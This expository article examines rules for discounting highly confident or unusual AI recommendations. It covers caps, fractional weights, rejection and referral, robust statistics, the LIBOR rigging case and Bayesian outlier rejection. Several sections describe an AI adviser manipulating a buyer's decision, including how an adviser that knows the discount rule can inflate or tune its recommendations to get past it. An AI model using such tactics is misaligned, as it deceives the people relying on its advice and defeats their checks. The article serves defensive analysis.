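# Discounting Highly Confident or Unusual AI Recommendations as a Defense Against Manipulation

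## What does it mean to discount an AI recommendation for being confident or unusual?

People and automated systems often get advice from an AI before making a decision. A doctor reads a program's assessment of an x-ray, a bank looks at a loan applicant's risk score, and purchasing software queries a language model about how much stock to order. The AI's advice may be wrong or overconfident, and it may also steer the decision toward an aim that the decision maker does not share. One defense is to discount the advice, which means applying any rule that gives it less weight than it would have if taken at face value. The discounts discussed here apply to advice that is very confident or far from what the decision maker expected.

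The idea has precedents in several fields. Psychologists have long measured how people combine an outside opinion with their own. Statisticians use winsorizing and the Huber loss to keep one extreme value from dominating an estimate. Economists study how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than their employer but has different goals. The clearest statement for AI advice is Dworczak and Smolin's *Robust Trust* (2026). In their model, an adviser reports honestly with a known probability and otherwise may send any message. The user gets the best guaranteed result by taking moderate reports at face value and replacing extreme ones with the nearest report at the edge of a "trust region". They describe highly confident or highly unusual outputs as "too informative to be trusted".

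### The parts of the decision

Suppose a purchasing system plans to order 100 units of a part, based on past sales. This is the starting decision, what the system would do without advice. An AI adviser then recommends 300 units with 95% confidence. A rule combines the two quantities into a final order, and the difference between the starting decision and the final order is the shift. Nobody knows yet what demand will be.

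Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, frames the problem similarly for organizations. The AI supplies evidence, a recommendation and a self-reported confidence score. Dixon keeps the three separate because an AI's confidence in an output does not by itself justify trusting it. The organization starts with a decision from a process it has validated independently.

A discount works best when the starting decision is made before anyone sees the advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. If the buyer stops thinking about the order once a confident number appears on the screen, the 100 becomes a careless guess, and limiting how far the order can move from it protects very little.

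### Confident and unusual are different properties

A recommendation is confident when the adviser attaches a high probability to it. It is unusual when it is far from the starting decision or from what other advisers recommend. If the starting decision is to order 100 units, "Order 105, with 99% confidence" is confident but not unusual, while "Order 300, but this is close to a guess" is unusual but not confident. A rule that discounts recommendations for only one of these properties will miss those that have only the other.

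The two measures of "unusual" can also give different results. If three other forecasting tools predict demand near 280, a recommendation of 300 is far from the plan but close to the other forecasts. The plan may be out of date, or all four tools may have been trained on the same bad data.

Confidence and unusualness are easiest to confuse when the advice is a probability. If 2% of similar patients have a disease, a report of 1% is very confident but barely unusual, while a report of 50% is very unusual but expresses no confidence either way. The two coincide only when the starting belief is 50%, because a report far from 50% must be close to 0% or 100%.

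Dworczak and Smolin work through a case of this last kind. A doctor must decide whether to order more tests for a patient who is as likely to be sick as healthy, using her own judgment and an AI's reading of an x-ray. Testing a sick patient and sparing a healthy one are equally valuable. If the AI is honest with probability p, and p is above one half, the lower end of the trust region is

(√((1 − p)(1 + 2p)) − (1 − p)) / 2p

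and the upper end is its mirror image. At p = 0.75 the region runs from about 0.36 to 0.64, so the doctor treats a report of 97% as if it were 64%. At p = 0.9 it runs from about 0.24 to 0.76. When p is one half or less, she ignores the AI altogether. These are severe discounts. They come from guarding against the most damaging message a dishonest adviser could send, and a doctor willing to assume something milder about the AI's failures would discount less.

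### Four rules

Write s for the starting decision, r for the recommendation and d for the final decision.

A cap moves d from s toward r by at most a fixed amount K. With K = 50, the order goes from 100 to 150. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes the same kind of cap for changes in people's preferences, with a maximum shift per step and a budget for the total shift over a longer period.

A fixed fractional weight averages the two numbers: d = (1 − w)s + wr. With w at one half, the order is 200. Dixon uses this form to describe the authority that an organization delegates to an AI. A weight of zero means following the organization's own reference decision, and a weight of one means following the AI entirely. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) instead uses the weight for the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice. A weight of one half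 then means ordering 300 half the time and 100 the rest. The average is still 200, but every order that follows the advice follows it completely, so limiting this share does not limit how far the advice shifts any one order.

Rejection means accepting r in full if it is within some threshold of s and keeping s otherwise. With a threshold of 50, the order stays at 100.

Referral uses the same kind of threshold, but when an output falls beyond it, no order goes out until someone checks. Dworczak and Smolin offer this as an alternative to clipping, and say the check could be additional tests, a second reading or explicit human sign-off.

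The rules come apart when the recommendation varies and the starting decision stays at 100:

| AI recommendation | Cap of 50 | Weight of one half | Rejection beyond 50 | Referral beyond 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| 150 | 150 | 125 | 150 | 150 |
| 160 | 150 | 130 | 100 | on hold |
| 300 | 150 | 200 | 100 | on hold |
| 1,000 | 150 | 550 | 100 | on hold |

The cap leaves modest advice alone and sets a known maximum on how much any recommendation can change the order. The weight reduces the effect of every recommendation, including sensible ones, without setting a maximum. With rejection, the effect drops abruptly at the threshold, so a recommendation of 150 adds 50 units to the order and a recommendation of 151 adds none. Referral has the same threshold, but what happens to recommendations above it depends on the person who checks them and how many other held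 orders that person has to check.

As written, all four rules respond to distance. To make them respond to confidence, a designer can put a ceiling on the stated probability before using it, or shrink the cap or the weight once the stated confidence passes some level. Common practice does the opposite, acting on an AI's output when its confidence is high enough and ignoring it otherwise. Dixon compared such a confidence threshold and four other simple rules with a policy that keeps adjusting the weight as evidence about the AI comes in. In the simulations, a rule that pulls decisions back toward the reference did best when the AI was persistently poor, while the adjusting policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. Dixon built the environments and chose the scoring, so the result is suggestive at most, but it fits the common-sense view that a strong fixed discount suits an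 adviser when there is good reason to expect little from it.

### What people do without a rule

People already discount advice, though they do not cap it. The standard experiment is the judge-advisor system, in which a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final answer. The weight on the advice is

(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

which is w in the formula for the fractional weight. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six such experiments with distances, calorie counts and historical dates, and placed the advice at set distances from each participant's own estimate. The weight was low for very close advice, mostly because participants did not bother to change their answer. It peaked when the advice was about 64% away and sagged a little after that. The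 absolute shift kept growing with distance. Far-off advice got somewhat less weight and still moved people further.

Something similar happens with AI advice. In the experiment behind *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked stocks and then saw an AI's ranking. The further their ranking was from the AI's, the more they moved toward it (a correlation of 0.40), but the less right they judged the advice (−0.23). Part of the first correlation is arithmetic, because someone who already agrees with the AI can't move closer to it. The second is harder to explain this way. Participants' greater doubt about more distant advice was not enough to prevent them from moving further toward it.

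In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants forecast figures for a city government using advice labeled as coming from an AI or a human. Fitted across all participants, the weight participants gave the advice was 0.65 for an official "enterprise AI" and 0.55 for both a personal AI assistant and a human expert. Averaging each person's weight instead gave around 0.4 for each source. In the purchasing example, weights between 0.4 and 0.65 turn a recommendation of 300 into an order of 180 to 230, so a weight of one half is a reasonable assumption for a human buyer with no rule to follow.

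### Three reasons why advice can be bad

An adviser can make an **honest error**, such as confusing cases with single units or extrapolating from a holiday week. A fractional weight is a sensible way to handle ordinary noise, and there is a standard way to set it. In the model that Liu and Sinchaisri use, the decision maker weighs each source by its precision, so one half is correct when the adviser's errors are typically as large as the uncertainty around the starting decision. A fractional weight is less effective against blunders. If an extra zero turns a recommendation of 100 into 1,000, a weight of one half still produces an order of 550, while the cap holds the order to 150. A discount is therefore useful against error mainly because it keeps rare large mistakes from turning into large orders, and it does little about small ones.

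An overconfident recommendation may be the best guess available, but it is stated with too much certainty. This can lead users to rely on the advice too heavily or give up their own doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found across five experiments that access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgment. When nothing was at stake, participants with the AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. The remedy is to lower the stated confidence to the level the adviser's track record supports. Limiting how far a recommendation can depart from the usual does not correct its confidence. If the right order is 60 units but the limit allows 105, "105, with 99% confidence" passes unchanged, and the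 99% may persuade the buyer not to check.

**Manipulation.** This is advice chosen to move the decision toward the adviser's aim and away from the decision maker's. Imagine that the adviser favors a supplier who profits from large orders. Unlike an honest mistake, the advice can now adapt to the rule. Liu and Sinchaisri derive the best recommendation for an adviser that knows how its advice will be combined with the starting decision. When there is no second source of advice, their formula reduces to

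r = s + (target − s) / w

If the buyer gives the recommendation a weight of one half, the adviser can get an order of 300 by recommending 500. If the buyer cuts the weight to one quarter, the adviser can get the same order by recommending 900. A fixed weight therefore does not protect against an adviser that knows the weight and can recommend any number. Under the cap, no recommendation can raise the order above 150.

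The adviser can still take the full 50 units, however, and a recommendation of 150 will not look strange. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) constructs another case of inconspicuous manipulation, in which an AI's false report agrees with all the data the user can check but directs a treatment to exactly the wrong patients. A small, steady bias may even call for a rule with the opposite shape to a cap. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a manager who knows the market better than headquarters does but always wants to invest somewhat too much. The rule with the best worst-case result allows a default investment, forbids everything just above it, and then allows a range of larger investments up to a ceiling, with the ends of the range drawn at random. The forbidden gap stops the manager from padding the default a little every time, because leaving the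 default is worth it to him only when he wants a big increase.

An AI that makes a good impression does not necessarily influence people. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot, another person, or nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more trustworthy, more convincing and more sycophantic than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ across the three groups.

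A buyer who sees "300, with 95% confidence" usually cannot tell which of these problems is present, if any. A rule that depends only on the output is appealing largely because the buyer can apply it without finding out.

### The central difficulty

The same feature makes the rule harmful when the AI is right. Suppose a competitor has just closed and demand really is 300. The cap that would have limited a false recommendation of 300 to 150 also limits the true one to 150, rejection leaves the order at 100, and referral loses time while someone confirms the recommendation. Loosening the limits reduces this loss but increases the loss from false recommendations. As Dworczak and Smolin show, a wider trust region can only help if the adviser is honest and can only hurt if it is not. Oberman likewise lists among a cap's drawbacks that it limits helpful influence along with harmful influence. The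 rule also limits good advice when it is most useful, because the correct recommendation is extreme when the starting decision is badly wrong. When the starting decision is nearly right, a cap rarely binds and a good adviser has little to add.

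## How do robust statistics limit the pull of one extreme value?

A buyer who gets a recommendation of 1,000 units has much the same problem as a surveyor with one absurd reading among sensible ones. Statisticians have worked on the surveyor's problem since the nineteenth century. With their methods, called robust statistics, they can calculate exactly how much effect a single bad value can still have.

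Tukey (1962), in *The Future of Data Analysis*, starts from surveyors' distinction between errors, which they have to live with, and blunders, whose effects they have to avoid. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected figures from engineering, medicine and seismology and concluded that data sets usually contain 5 to 10% wrong values. Even that share can do a lot of damage, because if a tenth of the values have three times the spread of the rest, they add as much variance as the other nine tenths together. Tukey points out that nobody can be sure from one data set which values are blunders, so a robust method applies the same limit to every value.

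### Seven estimates and six ways to combine them

Suppose seven people estimate a quantity and give 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 49. The mean is 16, which is higher than six of the seven estimates. Without the 49 it would be 10.5.

The median is the middle value, 11. Trimming one value at each end drops the 9 and the 49, and the remaining five average 10.8. Winsorizing one value at each end keeps seven values but changes the 9 to 10 and the 49 to 12, which gives an average of 10.86. The method is named after Charles Winsor, who was already handling outliers this way when Tukey met him in 1941. He replaced a suspect value with the nearest value that he did not seriously suspect, instead of throwing it out.

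The statistician Peter Huber took another route in 1964. The ordinary mean is the number that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible, and squaring is what gives a distant value so much power. Huber changed the penalty. For an error e and a threshold k, the Huber loss is

e² / 2 when |e| ≤ k

k|e| − k² / 2 when |e| > k

The slope of this penalty measures how hard a value pulls on the estimate. The pull grows with distance up to the threshold, as it does for the mean, and then stays at k. With k = 1.5, the upward and downward pulls of the seven estimates balance at 10.8. The 9 and the two 10s pull down by 1.5, 0.8 and 0.8, for a total of 3.1. The two 11s, the 12 and the 49 pull up by 0.2, 0.2, 1.2 and 1.5, also for a total of 3.1. Although the 49 is 38.2 away, it pulls only slightly harder than the 12.

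Some estimators go further and ignore distant values. Hampel proposed one in which a value's pull grows with its distance from the center, levels off, and then declines gradually to zero. In one version, the pull levels off at 2.5 times the "median deviation", starts to decline at 4.5 times, and reaches zero at 9.5 times. The median deviation is the typical distance of the values from their median, which is 1 here. The 49 is much farther from the center than 9.5, so it has no effect and the estimate is 10.5.

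The table shows what happens when the seventh estimate changes and the other six stay the same.

| Method | No seventh estimate | Seventh is 14 | Seventh is 49 | Seventh is 490 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5 | 11 | 16 | 79 |
| Median | 10.5 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Trimmed mean | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Winsorized mean | 10.5 | 10.86 | 10.86 | 10.86 |
| Huber estimate, k = 1.5 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
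| Hampel's estimate | 10.5 | 10.92 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Raising the false value from 49 to 490 adds 63 to the mean and doesn't change the other results. But most of the robust results are still a little higher than 10.5. This includes the trimmed mean, even though it drops the 49, because the calculation has to drop a value at the top. Without the 49, it would have dropped the 12, which is now included in the average.

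Hampel's estimate is the only one that a distant value does not change. It is also the only one that a false 14 moves further than a false 49, so someone trying to raise it would do better with a moderately high false value than an extreme one.

After winsorizing changes the 49 to a 12, the calculation counts 12 twice, so a small error in the original 12 has double the effect. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) remarks that trimming turned out to reduce the influence of extreme values without removing it, which is exactly what winsorizing was meant to do.

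Among the rules for AI advice, a fractional weight behaves like the mean, a cap behaves like the Huber estimate, and rejection beyond a threshold is what statisticians call hard rejection. In simulations Hampel reports, hard rejection did about as well as the best alternatives when the bad values were far from the rest. It did considerably worse than many other robust methods when the data merely had somewhat more values at middling distances than the normal curve predicts. Hard rejection has to treat each value as either completely good or completely bad, and that distinction is artificial at middling distances.

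### Influence and breakdown

Statisticians judge a method's resistance to bad data by how far one bad value can shift the result and by how many bad values it takes to ruin it.

The influence function is essentially a derivative, as Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes it. Let F be the distribution of the data and T(F) the estimate computed from it. Mix in a tiny share ε of values that all equal x, see how much the estimate changes, and divide by ε:

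influence of x = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + ε·(all values at x)) − T(F)] / ε

Tukey's sensitivity curve is a version of the influence function for actual data. It measures the effect of adding one value to a sample by multiplying the change in the estimate by the new sample size. For the mean in the example, adding 49 gives 7 × (16 − 10.5) = 38.5, and adding 490 gives 479.5. For the trimmed mean, both give 2.1. A method limits the pull of one extreme value when its influence function has a ceiling, which the mean's influence function lacks.

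The breakdown point is the share of bad values at which the estimate can become completely wrong. For the mean it is zero, because one value is enough. For a trimmed mean it equals the share trimmed at each end, here one value in seven. If the 12 also becomes 490, one 490 remains after trimming and the result jumps to 106.4. The median stays at 11 with two or three false values of 490, but becomes 490 with four. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) shows that estimators like Huber's own also reach the median's breakdown point of one half, and that those that ignore distant values typically fall slightly short.

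No robust statistic can protect against false values that make up more than half of the data, because the true values then look like the outliers.

Protecting against extreme values adds little variance when all the data are good. Tukey reports that the plain mean of eleven values from a normal distribution has a variance of 0.091. Winsorizing two values at each end raises it to 0.095, and trimming two at each end raises it to 0.102, roughly the effect of losing one of the eleven observations. When the data come from a Cauchy distribution, which regularly produces extreme values, the plain mean has infinite variance, while the winsorized and trimmed means have finite variance.

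Hampel warns that robust methods do not suit quantities such as incomes when the aim is the true average and the huge values are real. Sometimes an estimate should instead be made more extreme, since averages of several people's probability forecasts can be too cautious and improve when moved closer to 0 or 1.

Outliers can be hard to recognize without a robust estimate to begin with, as Loh points out in lecture notes on robust statistics, so simply deleting whatever looks odd is risky. A common rule deletes values more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the example of the seven estimates, the 49 inflates the standard deviation to 14.6, so it is only 2.26 standard deviations from the mean. The 490 is 2.27 away. No value in a sample of seven can be more than 2.27 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule would never delete anything.

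### How much bias can remain

Several false values can still push an estimate in the same direction even if the influence of each is capped. The standard way to calculate the worst case uses what Hampel calls the gross-error model, in which each value is good with probability 1 − ε and can be anything with probability ε.

Take the median, and suppose that the good values follow a normal curve centered on the truth. The most damaging thing the false values can do is all to lie on the same side, say above. The median b is then the point with half of all values below it, and only good values are down there. So

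(1 − ε) · Φ(b) = 1/2

where Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below b. Solving for b gives the worst-case bias, measured in standard deviations of the good values:

| Share of false values | Worst-case bias of the median |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.57 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 49% | 2.06 |
| 50% | unlimited |

If honest forecasts of demand have a standard deviation of 10 units, false forecasts can move the median by at most 1.4 units when they make up 10% of the total, and by at most 9.7 units when they make up 40%. Collecting more forecasts does not help if the false share stays the same. Switching to a different method does not help either, because Huber proved in 1964 that false values can move the median less, in the worst case, than any other estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data when every value shifts equally.

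How far the false values lie above the median does not affect the result. When 10% of the values are false, placing them 0.15 standard deviations above the truth shifts the median as much as placing them a million standard deviations above it. A manipulator therefore gains nothing by making them extreme and can hide them among the honest values without reducing their effect.

Much of the early theory ignored this kind of one-sided pressure. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, notes that theoretical work usually assumed a symmetric distribution, in which errors above and below the truth balance out. Errors from misplaced decimal points might balance out, but those from an adviser trying to push the estimate in one direction will not. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, drop the assumption of symmetry and choose estimators by their bias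 and variance together.

### One adviser and one starting decision

All of these methods need a majority of the values to be good, and the good values to be reasonably independent of each other. The purchasing system has two numbers, its own plan of 100 and the AI's 300.

With two values, the median equals the mean, so the recommendation gets a weight of one half. Trimming one value at each end leaves nothing to average. The Huber estimate with a threshold of 50 has no unique value, because at every order from 150 to 250 the plan pulls down by 50 and the recommendation pulls up by 50. One false value out of two is exactly the breakdown point, and it is impossible to tell from the two numbers alone which is wrong.

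A cap avoids this problem by treating the plan and the recommendation differently. For example, the designer can choose the order that minimizes the ordinary squared penalty for departing from the plan plus the Huber penalty for departing from the recommendation. With a plan of 100 and a threshold of 50, the order is the average of the plan and the recommendation until the recommendation reaches 200, so a recommendation of 120 gives an order of 110, and 150 gives 125. Beyond 200, the order stays at 150. This works only because the designer decided beforehand to limit the AI's pull on the order but not the plan's. The case for a cap therefore depends on what is known about the plan, which robust statistics does not address.

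Asking the AI seven times protects the buyer against some kinds of error but not others. If the model occasionally adds a zero, the other six answers will be normal and the median will discard the bad one. If the model misreads the sales history in the same way each time, all seven answers will be near 300, and so will the median. The same is true if the model is steering the order on purpose, even if the buyer asks seven copies of it running on different machines.

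Partial overlap is nearly as bad. When n values have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation c, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent values. Seven answers with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. A panel of several different AI advisers helps only so far as their errors really differ, and the number of advisers on the panel is a poor guide to that.

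### LIBOR, a trimmed average under attack

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), a set of benchmark interest rates, is a well-documented case of people trying to manipulate a robust average. Each day, a panel of banks reported what they would have to pay to borrow from other banks. According to the Financial Services Authority's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR* (2012), the US dollar rate was calculated by dropping the highest four and lowest four of sixteen submissions and averaging the other eight, which is a 25% trimmed mean. The banks' trade association said that about $350 trillion of swaps (contracts to exchange interest payments) and $10 trillion of loans depended on LIBOR.

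Many of the banks also traded contracts whose value rose or fell with the rate. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)* (2012), issued against Barclays, describes traders asking the employees who submitted the bank's rates to submit higher or lower ones. The employees regularly did so, changing the submission by one or more basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

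Trimming tightly limited how far one bank could move the published rate. If a bank goes from the bottom of the panel to the top, the middle eight shift up by one place, and the rate rises by one eighth of the gap between the fourth-lowest and the twelfth-lowest of the other fifteen submissions. When that gap is 2 basis points, one bank can move the rate by at most a quarter of a basis point. If the rate had been a plain average, a submission 100 basis points too high would have raised it by more than 6 basis points.

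A quarter of a basis point would still have been worth $500,000 to one yen trader. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which the Swiss bank UBS agreed was accurate, quotes this trader, who had $2 million at stake on each basis point.

Some traders at Barclays asked for the bank to be "kicked out" of the calculation, meaning that its submission should be extreme enough to be dropped. They understood that a dropped submission still affects the average because it pushes another bank's submission into it, just as the 49 still moves the trimmed mean.

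Trimming also amplified small distortions. A bank that shades its submission by 1 basis point while staying among the middle eight moves the rate by an eighth of a basis point, compared with a sixteenth in a plain average of all sixteen. Dropping the extremes gives more weight to the remaining submissions, including false ones that look ordinary.

The false submissions mostly looked ordinary. In one exchange, a UBS submitter who thought the unbiased figure was 0.69% agreed to submit 0.67%, but refused to go "7bp away from the truth" because that could get the bank banned. The US Department of Justice found that the yen trader sometimes asked for changes in small steps over time to avoid detection. According to the CFTC (2012), he and his colleagues made about 2,000 written requests in three years, covering 75% of the days on which UBS submitted yen rates.

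He recruited others to get past the limit on a single bank's influence. The CFTC found that UBS colluded with at least four other panel banks and got at least five brokers to spread false information or otherwise influence submissions. On 31 March 2009, he gave a broker a list of nine of the sixteen panel banks whose one-month submissions he wanted lowered. Six of the nine went down that day, and the published rate fell by one basis point. Market movement may explain some of the fall, since he noted that the rate had already slipped the day before. But when one person influences more than four of sixteen submissions, there is no limit on how far they can move a 25% trimmed mean, and with nine they can do the same to a median.

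The brokers mattered because the panel was less independent than it looked. One of them sent the banks a daily email of suggested rates, which he sometimes adjusted at the trader's request. The US Department of Justice found that one bank's submissions matched his suggestions at all eight listed maturities on 308 of 523 trading days in 2008 and 2009. In a later order against the broker ICAP, the CFTC found that panel banks had come to rely more on brokers' information during the financial crisis. A colleague of the broker who sent the emails explained that he could adjust the figures by a point or two, but that banks tended to ignore him if he strayed too far from the truth. The broker knew this and kept his adjustments small. The trader's manager put the scheme's success rate at 50 to 60% over six months in 2007.

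The CFTC found that UBS had at times succeeded in manipulating the official yen rate, and fined it $700 million. It fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reports.

The failure during the crisis was different, because the outlier may have been the more honest bank. Each submission was public, and a high one suggested that a bank was having trouble borrowing. Barclays believed that its rivals' submissions were too low for the state of the market. Its managers still told its submitters to come down toward the others so that Barclays would stop "sticking its head above the parapet" (CFTC, 2012). UBS managers ordered submissions in "the middle of the pack", and UBS stayed there almost every day from June 2008 to mid-2009, even after a quarterly loss of $7.59 billion. If Barclays was right about its rivals, trimming could not have corrected the rate, because most submissions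 were too low and the calculation would have discarded those that were not.

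## Is an extreme recommendation evidence of manipulation?

Most of the false LIBOR submissions looked ordinary, and the bank that stuck out may have been the more honest one. Whether an extreme recommendation should make a buyer suspicious depends on who tends to send such recommendations. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For a recommendation r,

odds of manipulation after seeing r = odds before × (chance a manipulator sends r) / (chance an honest adviser sends r)

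An unusual recommendation is evidence of manipulation only when a manipulative adviser is more likely to make it than an honest one. Its rarity alone doesn't show this, because it can be equally rare from both.

Confidence works the same way. Suppose 5% of advisers are manipulative and always claim to be at least 95% sure. If honest advisers claim to be that sure on 30% of questions, a confident answer raises the chance that the adviser is manipulative from 5% to 15%. If the questions are easy and honest advisers claim to be that sure on 90% of them, the chance rises only to 5.5%.

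The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through the problem in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Someone draws one number from an urn that holds a thousand, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces number 79. The announcement raises the probability that 79 was drawn from 1/1000 to 9/10, because a liar with no reason to prefer 79 would pick it only once in 999 lies. But if the liar has bet money on 79 and names it in one lie out of nine, the probability after the announcement is only 9/120, or 7.5%. In another version, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness reports white. The probability that the report is true is 9/1008, less than 1%, because anyone lying about a black ball has to say "white".

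All three reports describe an event with a prior chance of one in a thousand. They differ only in how many of the possible lies would result in the same report. An AI that recommends ordering 300 units resembles the first witness if its mistakes are spread across all possible order sizes, and the second if someone gains from large orders.

A second witness can make an unusual claim much more credible. Laplace imagines two witnesses, one who tells the truth nine times in ten and one who does so seven times in ten. Both report that number 2 was drawn from an urn of 100 numbers. The probability that they are right is 2079/2080, since two independent liars would rarely pick the same wrong number. If the urn held only two numbers, the probability would be 21/22. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the claim is unusual, provided that the witnesses' errors are independent. Some of the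 LIBOR banks colluded, and two copies of the same AI model can make the same mistake without colluding.

### A model with 5% false advice

In this model, the true value is the amount by which demand will differ from the buyer's plan. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Honest advice equals the true value plus an error with standard deviation 1. Five percent of advice is false, meaning that it is unrelated to the true value, and it has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. If one unit stands for ten parts and the plan is 100 parts, advice of 4 means "order 140".

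If the buyer knew that the advice was honest, the best estimate (the one with the smallest expected squared error) would be 0.8r, because the true value accounts for 4/5 of the variance of honest advice. If the buyer knew it was false, the best estimate would be 0. When the buyer doesn't know which it is, the best estimate is 0.8r times the probability that the advice is honest.

Honest advice has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5 and false advice has a variance of 100, so

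odds that advice is honest = 19 × (10 / √5) × exp(−0.095 r²)

where 19 is the ratio of honest to false advice overall. At r = 0 the odds are 85 to 1. At 4 they are still about 19 to 1, since honest and false advisers send a 4 about equally often and it reveals nothing about its source. After that they collapse, to about 1 to 5 at 8 and 1 to 10,000 at 12.

The best estimate is 3.0 after advice of 4, 1.0 after advice of 8, and practically 0 after advice of 12. It peaks at 3.6, when the advice is 5.5. The buyer therefore orders 130 parts when told 140, 110 when told 180, and the planned 100 when told 220. As the advice becomes more extreme, the buyer first moves further from the plan, then moves back towards it, and eventually ignores the advice, much as Hampel's estimator treats outliers.

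If false advice instead has the same spread as honest advice, but is still unrelated to the truth and still makes up 5% of the total, the size of a recommendation is not evidence of whether it is honest. The probability that it is honest is 95% at every r, and the best estimate is 0.95 × 0.8r, or 0.76r.

| Advice | Chance it is honest (wide false advice) | Best estimate | Chance it is honest (same spread) | Best estimate |
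|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 3.0 | 95% | 3.0 |
| 8 | 16% | 1.0 | 95% | 6.1 |
| 12 | 0.01% | 0.0 | 95% | 9.1 |

The second version has a uniform discount and no cap. A buyer who has received only moderate advice would have trouble telling which version applies, because the two estimates barely differ up to 4 and diverge above that, where the buyer has the least experience.

The share of false advice matters less than its spread. In the first version, cutting the share from 5% to 1% raises the estimate after advice of 8 from 1.0 to 3.2, but the estimate after advice of 12 is still zero.

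False advice with a standard deviation of 10 looks more like a malfunction than manipulation. A system might produce it by sometimes misplacing a decimal point or reading the wrong column. Someone trying to sell more parts would be unlikely to choose numbers at random, since half of them would fall below the plan. An extreme recommendation is therefore better evidence of a mistake than of bad intent. It can also result from the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best out of many is probably worse than estimated.

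### Which errors make a Bayesian reject an outlier?

The two versions are examples of a more general theory, which goes back to the statisticians Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979. They studied how a Bayesian estimate changes as one piece of information moves farther from the rest. The change depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly large errors become less probable as they grow.

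Keep the buyer's normal belief with standard deviation 2, and let the adviser's error have density f. The probability of a true value θ after advice r is proportional to

(prior probability of θ) × f(r − θ)

When advice is distant, the estimate shifts by roughly the prior variance, here 4, times the slope of the logarithm of f at that distance.

With normal errors, the slope keeps increasing with distance, so the estimate stays at 0.8r however large r is. Advice of 20 gives an estimate of 16. This estimate is strange because demand would have to be eight standard deviations from the plan and the adviser's error four standard deviations from zero. The estimate's standard deviation is still 0.89, as it would be if the plan and the advice had agreed. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, object to this kind of compromise because the result conflicts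 with both sources.

If errors follow a double exponential curve, the logarithm of f falls with a constant slope, so the shift levels off. With a standard deviation of 1 for the errors, the estimates after advice of 4, 8 and 12 are 3.2, 5.3 and 5.7, and no advice can push the estimate beyond a cap of 5.7. The Huber loss corresponds to errors that are normal in the middle and exponential in the tails, so a buyer who caps an adviser's influence is acting as if large errors were moderately more common than a normal curve implies.

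With still heavier tails, the slope itself shrinks toward zero. The Cauchy distribution is the standard example. For any fixed θ,

f(r − θ) / f(r) approaches 1 as r grows

which means that very distant advice is about equally likely whatever the truth is, and so drops out of the calculation. Advice of 100 with Cauchy errors of scale 1 moves the estimate by only about 0.08. Roughly speaking, a Bayesian rejects an outlier when its error distribution satisfies this condition and the prior has lighter tails. The first version of the mixture qualifies, because nearly all very extreme advice in it is false and false advice has nothing to do with θ.

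The theory applies equally to errors in the buyer's own plan. Suppose the adviser's errors are normally distributed but the plan is occasionally badly wrong, with demand following a Cauchy distribution around it. Then the buyer should reject the plan, and advice of 100 leads to an estimate of about 99.98. If both the plan and the advice have Cauchy errors of the same scale, the buyer has no reason to favor either. About half of the probability stays near the plan and half near the advice, however far apart they are, and the average of the two is almost certainly wrong.

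The decision to distrust an outlier depends on a judgment about which source is more prone to very large errors. Such errors are rare, so past data can't inform that judgment much. O'Hagan and Pericchi say that the mathematical proofs they review don't come close to covering models as complex as those in routine use. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) describes more recent work that extends the proofs to regression. The theory also takes the distribution of errors as given, but a manipulator can choose that distribution.

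### When the adviser knows the rule

Suppose a manipulator always wants a larger order and knows that the buyer expects false advice to vary widely and erratically. The best number to send is 5.5, which moves the buyer's estimate to 3.6. Any higher number would produce a lower estimate. But a buyer who realizes that manipulators send 5.5 will stop believing it, and the manipulators will switch to 5 or 6. The switching stops only when every number that manipulators use leads to the same estimate.

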